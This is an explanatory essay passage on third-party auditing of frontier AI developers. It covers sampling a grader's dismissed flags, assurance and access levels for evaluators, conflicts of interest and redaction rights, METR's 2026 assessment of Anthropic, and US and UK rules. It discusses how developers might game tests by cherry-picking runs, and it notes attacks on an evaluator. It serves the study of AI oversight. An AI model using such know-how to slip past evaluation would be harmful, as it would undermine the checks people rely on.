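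The transcripts and the grader's logs would show whether staff were right to dismiss replies the grader had flagged. Suppose they wrongly dismissed 50 bad replies. Then the grader caught 170 failures, not 120, which implies about 212 in all, and version 38 should have failed. An assessor who read 20 of the dismissed replies at random would find about five bad ones in an hour. The assessor has to draw the sample itself, because a developer could choose only good replies.

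Genuine transcripts can still mislead if the developer chose which run to submit. Suppose the test allows at most 200 failures, and a version averages 210 per run but meets the limit by chance in one run in four. A developer that runs the test five times and submits the best result will pass about three times in four.

Rerunning the developer's test is a useful but limited check. If the developer reported 200 failures and the assessor gets 215, chance could easily explain the difference. New conversations are more useful than the old ones, which the developer may have overfitted the model to. The assessor also needs to test the model that customers will get, and it can't be sure it is doing so if it sends its questions to the developer's servers.

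To find the other four runs, the assessor has to inspect the organisation. The assessor can compare the list of test runs with records of computer use, interview labellers without their managers present, and read messages from the days before the release. It can also ask which releases the evaluators have delayed, as bank regulators did when they looked for effective challenge.

### Assurance levels and access levels

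Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build frontier models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best. The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's findings:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. At this end of the scale, assessors rely more heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
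- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4, an assessor could rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, for technical and organisational reasons. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing, but they acknowledge how little current audits can establish.

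An assurance level depends on how much evidence the assessor saw and how the assessor obtained it. For example, 200 transcripts that the assessor copies directly from a chat system's logs support more confidence than 10,000 that the developer sends by email.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to come with a list of the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of only version 38 of the chat developer's model would be out of date in a week. The developer would do better to pay for an audit of what stays the same from week to week, such as the grader, the labelling and the release rule, with spot checks on individual versions.

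Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, look more closely at access. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and combine these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
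| AL2 | Grey-box: limited access to internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

More access should make assessors less likely to miss or overstate dangers. An assessor restricted to prompts may miss a dangerous ability that further training would bring out. An assessor with too little time may overstate a danger because it couldn't rerun a faulty test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. One person doing nothing else could read about 800 of the chat developer's short replies in five eight-hour days.

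These levels are designed for tests of dangerous abilities, and they aren't a good guide to what every assessor needs. An assessor checking the chat developer's failure rate would gain little from white-box access to the chatbot. The grader's prompt and verdicts and the human labels matter far more, and the developer could share them without revealing how it built the model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's different standards. Until regulators agree, a company can argue that a week of sending prompts is appropriate.

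### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

An assessor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay assessors. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns assessors to them, which would also stop a company from choosing the most lenient one. Where companies still choose their own assessors, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to discourage them from seeking out lenient ones. Several New York employers that chose and paid their own auditors under Local Law 144 never posted the results.

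The right to edit the report is just as important. A company should be able to point out factual errors, and it may need to remove details that would help an attacker. But if it can also make other cuts without disclosing them, readers can't tell whether a favorable report originally contained unfavorable findings. At a minimum, an assessor should insist on the right to disclose that the company removed something and whether the conclusions depend on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted version for the public and a complete one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators.

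Conflicts of interest go beyond fees and shares. An assessor may have helped design the safeguards it is checking, or its staff may hope to work for the company. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's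 models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can check only part of this. METR measured growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

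METR had better evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that they covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

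This is much better than undisclosed editing, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But the record is still far from checkable. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's report let METR see how close the company's estimate of its AI-driven research speedup was to a factor of two, which outsiders could not have found for themselves. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's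 leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how narrow the gap was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR could disclose that the check had been dropped, but could not finish it.

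METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR is funded by donations, by its own account, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it can't do this kind of work without Anthropic's permission.

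Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a much stronger reason to keep the evidence from the public than to keep it from a government institute or a second assessor that has promised confidentiality and doesn't build models. Either could have checked whether the evidence supports METR's reading and published a one-page opinion.

### The rules at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part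 of the deal for the companies as "police yourselves". Federal legislation may follow the accord.

The accord leaves the audits largely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't establish who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic and a consultant's afternoon reviewing slides could both count as an independent assessment. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint is easy to verify against the case above.

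State law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 also has a useful rule on redactions. Companies may cut trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they can and keep the complete version for five years.

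New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers both laws and Illinois's SB 315. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a non-binding discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. These would lay the groundwork for certifying individual assessors. The government also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods.

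| Rules | Must assessors see the underlying records? | Does anyone accredit assessors? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No legal right, so access depends on what the company agrees to | No defined qualifications |
| California's SB 53 | No, because it doesn't require an outside assessment | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | No |
| UK roadmap | No, but it plans guidance on access | Not under the roadmap itself, which plans the groundwork for certification |

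Access to records is probably a better place to start than accreditation, because even an excellent assessor can't check records it never sees, and readers can at least judge a named assessor without accreditation by its published work. But a hospital buying a chatbot won't have time to do that for a dozen assessors. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an assessor's accreditation.

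### False comfort or a workable start

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

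The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't end its supervisor's examination, whereas Anthropic ended the check of its computing by its own decision. There is more evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to be critical. METR (2026) wrote in a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the wording. Anthropic still invited METR back, which a company looking for a compliant assessor would not have done. But published criticism doesn't show what an assessor chose not to write, or what it would have found with more access.

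A frank assessment can still mislead readers who mistake a narrow finding for a broad one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of it. A buyer who hears only that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could easily assume that the review covered much more than it did.

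Developers reply that some information is dangerous to share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues agree that the risks are real. An evaluator with grey-box access could work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and one that works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how between them.

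Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. It restricts who knows what, with six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), and uses code names for its most sensitive work on unreleased models.

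These risks justify controls on how assessors see the evidence, and other industries already use such controls. Charnock and colleagues suggest reading rooms on the company's premises, temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and confidentiality agreements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly gave the METR team workspace and company equipment, while keeping the right to require redactions. A company can use these controls without choosing its assessor or deciding what the assessor may investigate.

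The shortage of assessors is a better argument for moving slowly. Giving all six signatories of the accord the attention that METR gave Anthropic, all year round, would take only about 15 people. But METR was studying one question, and its staff needed to understand training data, benchmarks and how a frontier company works. People with those skills can usually get jobs at the companies they would be assessing. That makes a long waiting period fairer to the public, but it also makes recruitment harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their specialists, since few have experts in AI testing, security and governance at once.

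Cost matters more for small developers. Desai warns that if only large companies can afford an assessment, much of the market will go without. An assessor could check the chat developer without placing a team in its offices for 11 weeks. After the tests are over, the assessor could pick eight weeks of the year at random and read 20 dismissed flags from each. If staff had been wrongly dismissing failures in 13 of the 52 weeks, the sample would include at least one of those weeks about 92% of the time. The reading would take eight hours a year. The check would work only if the developer had kept the logs and couldn't choose the weeks.
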